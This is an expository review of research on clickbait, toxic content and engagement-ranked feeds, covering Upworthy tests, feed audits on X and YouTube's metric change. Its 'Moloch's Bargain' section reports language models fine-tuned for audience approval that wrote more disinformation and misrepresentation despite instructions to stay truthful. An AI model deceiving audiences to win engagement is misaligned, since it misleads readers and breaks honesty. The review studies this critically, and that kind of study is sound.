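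Asking a question in a headline seems to be a poor way to make people curious. Across 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates, Jung and An found that headlines with a question mark tended to get lower click rates than those without one, with a correlation of −0.17. They also cite research on the Upworthy archive that found a 5.2% higher click rate for headlines containing numerals, after controlling for other features.

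Clickbait may also become less effective over time. Headlines from later in the archive got fewer clicks, which Robertson and colleagues think could be because the style worked best when it was new. A fixed list of provocative phrases would lose its effect in the same way, but a feed that keeps retraining can replace the old phrases with new ones.

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, may not have assigned headlines at random. They think the site's caching system, which stores copies of pages to load them faster, was probably responsible. The affected tests ran from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014, and the team now discourages researchers from using them to study cause and effect. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the archive*, the team also worked with the researchers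 behind six published studies to recheck their results and found that the problem had not materially affected any of them.

The more important limit is that all these tests come from one publisher and were run more than ten years ago. They show that wording can change clicks when the story stays the same, but the effect could be much larger or smaller on another site or today.

### Hiding toxic posts

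Upworthy's tests changed a few words at a time. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested a much bigger change by removing the rudest posts from people's feeds for six weeks.

In July 2022, researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks, then began hiding toxic posts and comments from 391 of them without telling them. A model scored each text from 0 to 1 based on the share of people who would probably call it toxic, meaning so rude or disrespectful that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, usually in less than half a second. This removed about 7% of what the platforms would otherwise have shown and lowered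 the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

The platforms' rankers had no data on what the extension had hidden, and they kept showing the treated users content as toxic as the control group's. The experiment therefore measures how people react to less toxicity when the platform doesn't adjust in response.

| Change per user per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | −1.3 (9%) | No clear change | −0.6 (7%) |
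| Posts and comments offered | −16.5 (23%) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Advertisements offered | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%), weak | Not measured |
| Clicks to open comments | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | Not measured |
| Likes, posts and reposts | −0.5 (10%), weak | No clear change | +0.2, weak |

"Offered" includes items the extension hid, so those numbers fell only because people scrolled less. "Weak" marks results significant only at the 10% level. Time spent and content consumed both fell clearly on Facebook. On Twitter, people made fewer visits and opened fewer comment sections but did not clearly spend less time.

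An index combining all the engagement measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. The drop was significant at the 1% level in the main analysis, but only at the 10% level after accounting for the similarity in each person's behaviour from day to day. The effect was stronger among people whose feeds had been more toxic to begin with.

People also spent about 1.8 more minutes a day on other social networks, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that cleaned up its feed might therefore lose some of its users' time to a competitor. The treated users' own posts became about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. This suggests that a feed can also become more provocative because people who see hostile posts write more of them.

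The fall in engagement has other possible explanations. Removing 7% of a carefully ranked feed might make it duller, whatever the 7% contained. The extension also hid the visible comments under a toxic post, including polite ones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that an earlier experiment on Facebook reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources without affecting time spent, and that hiding toxic posts barely changed the mix of topics in people's feeds.

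The second experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues avoids the problem by measuring real clicks on posts that no algorithm had chosen. They showed posts to 4,120 people in an online survey and varied how toxic the posts were. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click to read the comments, an increase of about 18%, although they earned nothing extra for doing so. The researchers interpret this as curiosity.

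The survey also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a future task. The evidence that they wanted more to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one was only suggestive, and there was no significant difference for a post with swearing. People found the hateful post less entertaining than its neutral version and the sweary one more entertaining. A ranker that counted clicks on comments would tend to promote both the hateful post and the sweary one.

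A click on a toxic post is poor evidence that the feed has harmed anyone. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts for six weeks in an experiment with 664 people, and found that symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people may have felt lonelier, or less morally superior to others.

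### What people say and what they click

People tend to say that they don't want clickbait. *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, 2026), published in *PLOS ONE* in November 2026, reported an online experiment with 203 adults. Participants rated mock social media posts that were either true or false and written either as clickbait or plainly. They said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, especially the clickbait.

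They also found clickbait less truthful and credible, and it hurt true posts more than false ones. Engagement fell mainly among people who scored higher on a test of news media literacy. Those who scored lower were more likely to find clickbait credible.

This result seems to conflict with the Upworthy tests and the toxicity experiment, partly because the studies measured different things. The Upworthy tests counted clicks, which are private and take no effort, whereas Vijaykumar asked about liking, commenting and sharing, which can look like endorsements. The toxicity experiment measured both kinds of reaction. Hiding toxic posts clearly reduced clicks on comment sections but had little clear effect on likes and reposts, perhaps because some people want to see a fight but don't want others to know they enjoy it.

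Rating a post also gives people time to think. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, system 2 answers a survey question, while system 1 may click on a headline in a feed before system 2 has considered it. People may also want to give a sensible answer, or may not know how they behave at the end of a long day. And a mock post can't satisfy anyone's curiosity, because it doesn't lead to an article.

Stated intentions and clicks can disagree even if everyone predicts their own behaviour correctly. Suppose 1,000 people would each click a plain headline 1% of the time. Rewriting it as clickbait puts off 950 of them, whose click rate falls to 0.5%, but the other 50 now click 20% of the time. Most people would correctly say the clickbait makes them less likely to click, yet expected clicks rise from 10 to about 15.

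| | Plain | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks from 950 people | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| Expected clicks from 50 people | 0.5 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 14.75 |

The clickbait version gets almost 50% more clicks, although 95% of people are less likely to click it. If people rated their interest on a seven-point scale, that 95% might rate the clickbait version one point lower and the other 5% three points higher, which would lower the average by 0.8. A survey would then correctly show that most people are less interested in the clickbait, even though a click predictor would correctly learn to favour it. With enough data about each user, the recommender would show the clickbait only to the 5%.

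None of the studies establishes how much each of these explanations matters. Researchers could learn more by asking people how likely they are to click on a set of headlines and then putting the same headlines in their feeds a few weeks later.

### Language models that predict the winning headline

Models can also learn from clicks which headlines people prefer. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) asked people to pick the catchier headline from pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates, and concluded that spotting engaging content is hard even for humans.

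Jung and An compared a language model's predictions when it is simply asked with its predictions after training on clicks. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on Upworthy tests from before October 2014. They then gave it pairs of headlines from later tests and checked how often it picked the one with more clicks, which guessing would get right half the time.

| Method | Correct pairs |
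|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on clicks | About 75% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on shares of clicks | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on counts of clicks | 87.4% |

All of the fine-tuning here is supervised. The version trained on counts fits this formula:

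click rate = σ(appeal of the article + appeal of the headline)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model learns the second term from the text. The training procedure estimates the article's appeal separately for each test, so clicks that the story would have attracted anyway don't raise the headline's estimated appeal. If one headline's appeal is 0.4 higher than another's, switching to it raises a click rate of 1% to about 1.5%, or one of 0.5% to about 0.74%.

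A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks, did better than Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most capable models of 2026. A related Claude model reached only 71.2% when shown the ten most similar training pairs with their answers. The important information seems to be in the record of clicks, and general knowledge about people is a poor substitute.

Headlines with a question mark got fewer clicks, but Qwen3-8B preferred them when Jung and An asked it to choose. Opus correctly favored headlines without one, but recovered less than half of the effect. Models trained on clicks came close to the real pattern. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) studied 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline contained a question and the other didn't. According to Jung and An, a language model's raw predictions in that study recovered only 39%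 of the real effect.

The 87% figure slightly overstates the trained models' accuracy, because Jung and An built the test from the most clearly different pair in each experiment and left out experiments with no clear difference. When the best version had to pick the winner from all the headlines in an experiment, usually about four, it succeeded 47% of the time. Jung and An also considered whether the model might have seen the archive during its original training, and found that it could complete almost none of the headlines from memory. This doesn't rule out subtler forms of recall.

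Wording matters less for some other reactions. On a dataset of short videos, the trained model predicted which of two would hold people's attention longer only 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. This dataset suggests that a ranker that predicts watch time from titles alone would have little to exploit. On a dataset of news clicks, the model picked the article that a reader chose 31% of the time, and 40% when its input also included the reader's history.

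Jung and An's results support the claim that a supervised model can learn which wording gets clicks, including patterns that people and untrained models miss. But the study didn't measure whether the winning headlines were more misleading, and it doesn't show how much of that wording exploits an impulse or just describes the story better.

### From predicting headlines to writing them

An operator can use a model that predicts clicks on headlines to help generate them, without any further training. A language model drafts ten headlines, the predictor scores them, and the operator publishes the one with the highest score. This is a form of rejection sampling, which *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) combines with generative AI to increase user engagement. A feed that sorts by predicted clicks works similarly, except that here the candidates are written for the purpose. The operator can also generate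 more drafts if none of the first ten is provocative enough.

Another approach steers a headline while it is being written. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses a method called FUDGE, in which a second model predicts every few words whether the finished headline will have a certain property. The system then makes words that lead towards that property more likely, or less likely if the property is unwanted. An editor can adjust the strength of the system's two guides to get anything from a neutral paraphrase to a more engaging headline that is still acceptable.

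The guides are supervised models trained on neutral news headlines and on clickbait versions that a language model wrote using a list of known tactics. The training data included no clicks, so the system can recognise the kind of clickbait a language model writes. That may differ from what readers click, given how badly the untrained models did on question marks.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories. Each simulated person read two versions of a message, wrote down some thoughts and chose one version.

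In their simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, they threw away the version that most of the audience had rejected and trained the model to reproduce the other:

loss = −log P(chosen message | source material)

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set of examples. As with a click predictor, the loss does not reward persuasion. The pressure to persuade comes from the filter, which determines what the model learns to imitate. If the audience picks the more exaggerated pitch slightly more often, the training set will contain slightly more exaggeration than the model's own writing did.

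The other method, text feedback, adds a second term that trains the model to predict what the audience wrote about both versions. This is also supervised, because it raises the probability of recorded text. The comments are meant to show which parts of a pitch worked, whereas a choice shows only which pitch won. Both methods are myopic, since each message succeeds or fails on a single reaction.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new material, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, compared the messages with the source material and flagged misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other messages.

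| Task and model | Win rate: rejection | Win rate: text feedback | Flagged: untrained | Flagged: rejection | Flagged: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
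| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's best-known finding is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts with text feedback. The disinformation rate nearly tripled from a low starting point, rising from about 17 posts to about 49 in a test with 1,024 news articles. Populist language also became more common in the campaign statements, for example rising from 26.7% to 30.0% for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Both increases occurred even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

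Llama's social media posts were an exception. They won more often after training and contained less disinformation, so attracting an audience doesn't always require deceiving it. Qwen's sales pitches were also unusual, because misrepresentation rose by about half while the win rate hardly changed. That may be due to chance, since the increase was only about four or five flagged pitches out of 1,024.

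The deception is sometimes mild. In one example, a news article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people. The model trained with text feedback wrote that it had killed 80, while the untrained model gave no number. In another, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which wasn't in the product description, while the untrained model didn't mention the material. Perhaps the audience preferred more detailed messages, and a model that includes more details will get more of them wrong. Those errors would still mislead people, but the model could make them without having learned that falsehoods appeal to the audience.

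El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, sex, education, income and location instead of life stories. Win rates, populism and misrepresentation rose again. The other results were less consistent. Averaged over both models and both methods, disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts fell by 5.7%, whereas it had risen by 22.1% with the first audience. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 77% with text feedback and fell by 12% with rejection fine-tuning. If changing the description of a simulated audience can reverse a result, it is hard to say how training with a real audience would have changed the model's behaviour.

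### What a simulated audience leaves out

The simulated reader, GPT-4o-mini, compares two messages side by side and writes down its reasoning before choosing, which people scrolling through a feed don't do. It also can't waste time or regret wasting it, so the experiment can't show whether the winning messages exploited a human impulse.

A simulated audience can also have its own biases. El and Zou acknowledge that it may favour text that matches its own style, so some of the gains could come from models learning to write in the style GPT-4o-mini favours. Jung and An's results suggest that these biases can even be the opposite of real readers' preferences. The untrained Qwen model favoured headlines with question marks, so a headline-writing model trained on its choices would learn to ask more questions and would probably lose clicks on a site like Upworthy. Jung and An also cite a study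 in which simulated customers expressed only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy.

Real readers may also be harder to fool. El and Zou point out that readers can use outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the deception that training produces. But most people won't look up what a watch case is made of before clicking on the watch.

To test whether the gains would carry over to people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly its win rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing to humans. But the experiment covered only sales pitches by one model, whose misrepresentation rate had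 risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%. It didn't test the social media posts where disinformation nearly tripled. Participants also only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and made no actual purchases.

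## Audits of deployed feeds

Headline tests and models trained on their results cannot establish what a live feed has learned. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a note on the AI Alignment Forum, apparently in 2021. Shah wrote that people often worry that recommenders are addictive or create filter bubbles, but that the widely read arguments for these worries are weak. Shah considered an armchair theory about billions of very different people "only slightly better than a monkey throwing darts" and thought even medium-quality data should override it.

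Shah argued that many of the supposed problems seem to have existed before recommenders did. The people who study recommenders and still see a problem may have entered the field because of the weak arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies that change their feeds after public criticism may be reacting to the criticism, whether or not the problem was serious. That possibility also weakens an argument by Carroll and colleagues, who took companies' efforts to push down angry posts and clickbait as a sign that their rankers favour such content.

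Another commenter replied that companies have an obvious incentive to train systems that keep people on their platforms. Shah answered that this justified raising the hypothesis, but not concluding that it was likely.

Shah was mostly discussing claims about addiction, filter bubbles and polarisation. These are bigger than the claim of one-step exploitation, because a feed could favour provocative posts without addicting or polarising anyone. The demand for data applies to the smaller claim too, and several teams have since collected posts from real users' feeds, mainly on X.

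### Anger beyond what users follow

A feed full of angry posts may simply reflect the accounts its owner follows. Milli and colleagues point out that, in studies of YouTube, people often reached channels with extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. Researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to these videos.

They designed their own audit of Twitter, published in final form in March 2025, to separate the ranker's choices from the user's. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. The team had preregistered its hypotheses and analysis plan.

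Each number below is the difference between the engagement-ranked timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
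| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The team tested 26 outcomes, and the significant results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. They were also similar when GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged the tweets in place of the readers.

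Readers reported more happiness with the ranked timeline, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to find rankers that bring people back. Perhaps the angry tweets didn't drive people away from Twitter, or perhaps they did but other features of the ranked timeline offset that effect.

This audit's closest evidence of one-step manipulation is what people said they wanted to see. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, yet participants in the audit said they wanted its political tweets less than those from a chronological timeline. This may resemble the earlier headline example, in which clicks rose while satisfied reads fell. But participants may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy political fights, and for tweets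 as a whole they slightly preferred the ranker's choices.

The comparison has some limits. The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated every tweet, whereas people scrolling through a feed skip most of them.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same data. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility, and more happiness.

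However, almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side and about as much towards the other side. A Democrat, for instance, would see fewer Republican attacks on Democrats but about as many Democratic attacks on Republicans. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore be calmer but more of an echo chamber. Readers' opinions of the two sides were not significantly different from those under Twitter's ranking.

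This may be partly because there were so few tweets to choose from. Twitter's ranker had picked about half of them, and polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The team also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

### Posts that clash with readers' values

In a later audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users to test whether X promotes posts that fit what people care about. They collected the feeds in September and October 2024 and used quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

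Participants filled in a survey based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers 19 values such as tradition, security and caring for others. An AI model labelled each post with the values it expressed. The team compared the "Following" feed, which shows posts by accounts the user follows, with the ranked "For You" feed.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that people mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the values of the posts X amplified correlated negatively overall with the user's own. X tended to promote posts about following rules, tradition and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

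To find out why, the team recorded participants' likes, reposts and replies for 24 hours. The posts that people liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to clashed slightly with their values on average. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, so Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates this when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

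A rare reaction can still matter a lot if the ranker gives it a high weight. Under X's August 2026 weights, a reply counts for 5 and a like for 0.5. If 6.8% of interactions are replies and the rest are likes, then for every 100 interactions, replies contribute 34 points and likes 46.6, so replies supply about 42% of the total. The weights in 2024 may have been different, but in the 2023 formula a reply also counted for far more than a retweet.

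Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which someone argues with a post, X predicts more replies from them to similar posts, and they see more of those posts. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers call X's emphasis on replies "the smoking gun". But they didn't change anyone's replies or any of X's weights, so the loop remains a plausible interpretation of the correlations.

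They found that the amplified content was over four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans, but this result has another possible explanation. Petrova reports that posts popular across the platform fitted Republican values better. A ranker that promoted popular posts to everyone would therefore show Democrats more posts that clash with their values, even if it had learned nothing from their arguments.

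Data from 2023 fit this explanation too. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the ranked feed raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Epstein told 404 Media that the difference between the parties could come from the supply of right-wing posts or from how Democrats respond to posts they dislike.

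People may want to read posts that clash with their values. Someone who cares about nature might want to know about a plan to drill in a national park, and might reply to a post about it to correct a mistake. The study measured what people value in life, while Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted to see each tweet, which tests more directly whether the feed serves them.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that feeds can be sorted by values. They let people choose how much weight their feeds gave to different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein worries that such feeds could create "value echo chambers", much like the side effect that Milli and colleagues found.

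### What X's former head of product said

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded in a post that 404 Media quotes. Bier confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said it no longer did. "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor," Bier wrote. Bier added that the company knew angry replies were leading people to see more ragebait. In July 2026, X multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

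To illustrate such a change with invented numbers, suppose a user has a 1% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photograph and a 5% chance of replying to a stranger's insult. With a weight of 5, replies add 0.05 to the photograph's score and 0.25 to the insult's. Multiplying the photograph's 0.05 by 15 raises it to 0.75, so the photograph now ranks higher. The model still predicts that the user is more likely to reply to the insult, so X can hide what a predictor has learned by changing only how its predictions are scored.

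Bier's post is valuable because outsiders can't see which part of the ranker promotes what. It attributes ragebait to a model that predicts whether people will reply, as we would expect if the ranker had learned one-step manipulation. But Bier did not define ragebait or publish the measurements, and had an interest in presenting the problem as solved. The model may have learned to recognise certain subjects or authors rather than provocative wording.

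There is some evidence that X made a change of this kind. Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they're fixing it)* relays Bier's earlier admission that the algorithm was "missing" data about people who follow each other, and a promise to make their posts more visible to one another. *Twitter Thoughts For You*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an AI model's count of the first 300 items in its author's feed before and after the change. The share from accounts the author followed rose from 27% to 37%. The count covers only one feed and doesn't measure how angry the posts were.

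### Effects on the people who read the feeds

Two experiments on X changed what people saw and measured the effects. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the study.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarisation, meaning hostility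 towards the opposing party.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people keep following these accounts after the algorithm is turned off. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in other ways.

After the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed had about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. A chronological baseline can therefore contain some of the ranker's earlier influence, and any audit that compares it with the ranked feed will miss that part.

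*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that kept the algorithmic feed but changed its order. For ten days in the summer of 2024, 1,256 people used a browser extension. It left their feeds unchanged for the first three days, then spent seven days moving hostile political posts down for some people and adding them for others. An AI model classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence.

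People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare these shifts to about three years of change in US society. Anger rose or fell by about five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no such effects. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. The researchers had predicted that this would reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. A second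 experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut 23,377 people's exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The first Meta experiment switched an algorithm off and found no political effect, and switching the algorithm off on X had none either. Gauthier and colleagues' findings on polarisation also agree with those of the Meta studies. Piccardi and colleagues did change polarisation, but they removed about 91% of the hostile posts that people would have seen, which is a much more targeted change than switching to a chronological feed. The studies also differed in platform, year and research question.

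The null results are at most weak evidence against one-step exploitation, which doesn't require any change in people's politics. The first Meta experiment contains some evidence of amplification, because Facebook users saw less uncivil content once the algorithm was off. But they also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which Facebook's ranking seems to have limited.

### Other ways to get an angry feed

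The audits give good evidence that Twitter's ranker amplified angry tweets in early 2023. The ranker could have done so without learning that provocative wording gets a reaction.

Twitter's ranker may have learned to promote political posts regardless of their hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. In their participants' feeds, 32% of posts were political, and about a third of those were hostile, or 10.6% of all posts. If a ranker raised the political share to 48% while ignoring hostility, the hostile share would rise to about 16%. This can't fully explain the results on Twitter, because Milli and colleagues found the largest increase in anger when they compared political tweets only with other political tweets. Piccardi and colleagues' comparison was also exploratory.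 In their main results, people who saw more hostile posts had a repost rate of 1.07%, against 0.52% in the control group, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Posts by strangers, which appear only in the ranked timeline, may also be angrier than posts by people the user follows. If 20% of posts by followed accounts and 40% of posts by strangers are angry, a ranked timeline that drew half its posts at random from each group would have 30% angry posts, compared with 20% in the chronological timeline. An audit would report this difference as amplification even though the ranker had learned nothing. Comparing only the posts by followed accounts in each timeline would remove this effect.

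Popularity is another possible cause. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 722 comments, compared with 145 in the chronological one. If angry posts spread because people repost them, a ranker that favours popular posts will also favour angry ones. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, a study of Facebook and Twitter, linked posts about political opponents to higher engagement, but the link is correlational and the study couldn't determine what the platforms' algorithms contributed. Popularity is also partly a result of ranking, since a post that X shows to more people gets more comments.

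Writers supply what gets attention, as the models of publishers predict. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) reports that members of the US Congress get far more engagement when they attack the other party than when they describe their legislative achievements. Politicians who notice this may attack more often. But that would make both the ranked and chronological feeds angrier, so supply can't easily explain a gap between two feeds drawn from the same accounts at the same time.

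Hand-set weights are a different sort of explanation, because their effect depends on what the model has learned. If the model predicted the same chance of a reply for every post, a high weight on replies would add the same amount to every score and leave the order unchanged. The weight affects the order only because the model has learned to predict which posts people will answer. Other choices made by hand can favour provocative posts without relying on those predictions. If a company boosted paying subscribers, and they happened to write angrier posts, the feed would become angrier whatever the model had learned.

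### Tests that would tell the causes apart

Researchers with access to the live model could extend the earlier rewording test by also varying how many replies a post already has. The invented results below show the predicted chance that a user replies to each of four versions of a post with the same author and subject.

| | No replies yet | Already has many replies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 1.0% | 2.9% |
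| Provocative wording | 1.1% | 3.0% |

This ranker would amplify provocative posts if they usually had more replies, since it would typically predict a 3.0% chance of a click for them and 1.0% for neutral posts. The wording accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of that difference, and the number of replies accounts for 1.9. An audit of the feed would find the same amplification if the ranker responded strongly to the wording instead. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would need many posts in two versions, and human readers to check that both versions contain the same facts. They could also swap the author's name or the subject.

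Outsiders could run the test on X's miniature model, but the live one might give different answers.

A platform could check the effect of its weights without showing anyone a new feed by taking the stored predictions for one day's candidate posts and sorting the posts again with different weights. In the earlier example, a post that dares readers to disagree outscored a museum's photograph by 0.19 to 0.12. Cutting the weight on a reply from 5 to 0.5 lowers the post's score to 0.055 and the photograph's to 0.075, so the photograph wins. If most of the extra anger in a real feed disappeared when the reply weight was cut, the cause would be the reply predictions combined with a high weight. The platform could then change the wording of posts to see what affects those predictions.

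Researchers without access to the model can still run experiments on users. They could ask a randomly chosen half of their participants not to reply to anything for a month. If Epstein and colleagues are right about the feedback loop, those people's feeds should come to fit their values better than the other half's. No difference between the halves would suggest that popularity or supply matters more, or that a month is too short. Gauthier and colleagues warn that platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling anyone. Comparing the two halves over the same weeks helps with this, though the platform may no longer use the same ranker when the results are published.

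A ranker that clearly responded to wording might still be serving its readers. To find out, researchers would have to show people both versions of a post, record which one they clicked or replied to, and ask them the next day whether it had been worth their time. A ranker that favoured the provocative version would be exploiting an impulse if people reacted to that version more and also regretted it more. If they were equally glad to have read either version, the ranker might just have learned that they enjoy arguments.

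## What happened when platforms changed the metric

Platforms can run tests like these on their live feeds but rarely publish the results. They do sometimes explain why they changed a ranking target. These explanations describe how the old target affected the feed, and some include measurements from millions of users.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that got views, and a view began with a click. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube wrote that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching, and gave the example of "cleavage thumbnails". In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube describes a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like footage of a Wimbledon match and finds someone in a bedroom talking about it. The fan tries another video, gets the same sort of thing, and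 has to keep clicking to find the match.

When YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. The drop is hard to interpret. A tennis fan who finds the match on the first click instead of the fourth is better off, even though views fall by 75%. But the missing views could also include short videos that people had enjoyed. YouTube reported that total viewing time rose, without saying by how much. It also had a commercial reason to want more viewing, since households still watched several hours of television a day.

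Watch time makes some misleading titles unprofitable:

watch time per impression = P(click) × average minutes watched after a click

Suppose 6% of people click on an honest title and watch for five minutes, which averages 0.3 minutes per impression. A misleading title gets 10% to click, but they leave after one minute, which averages 0.1 minutes. A click ranker picks the misleading title, while a watch-time ranker picks the honest one. A title that exaggerates more carefully, so that 10% click and stay for 3.5 minutes, averages 0.35 minutes and beats the honest title on both metrics. YouTube's tool for testing titles has picked winners by watch time per impression since December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026).

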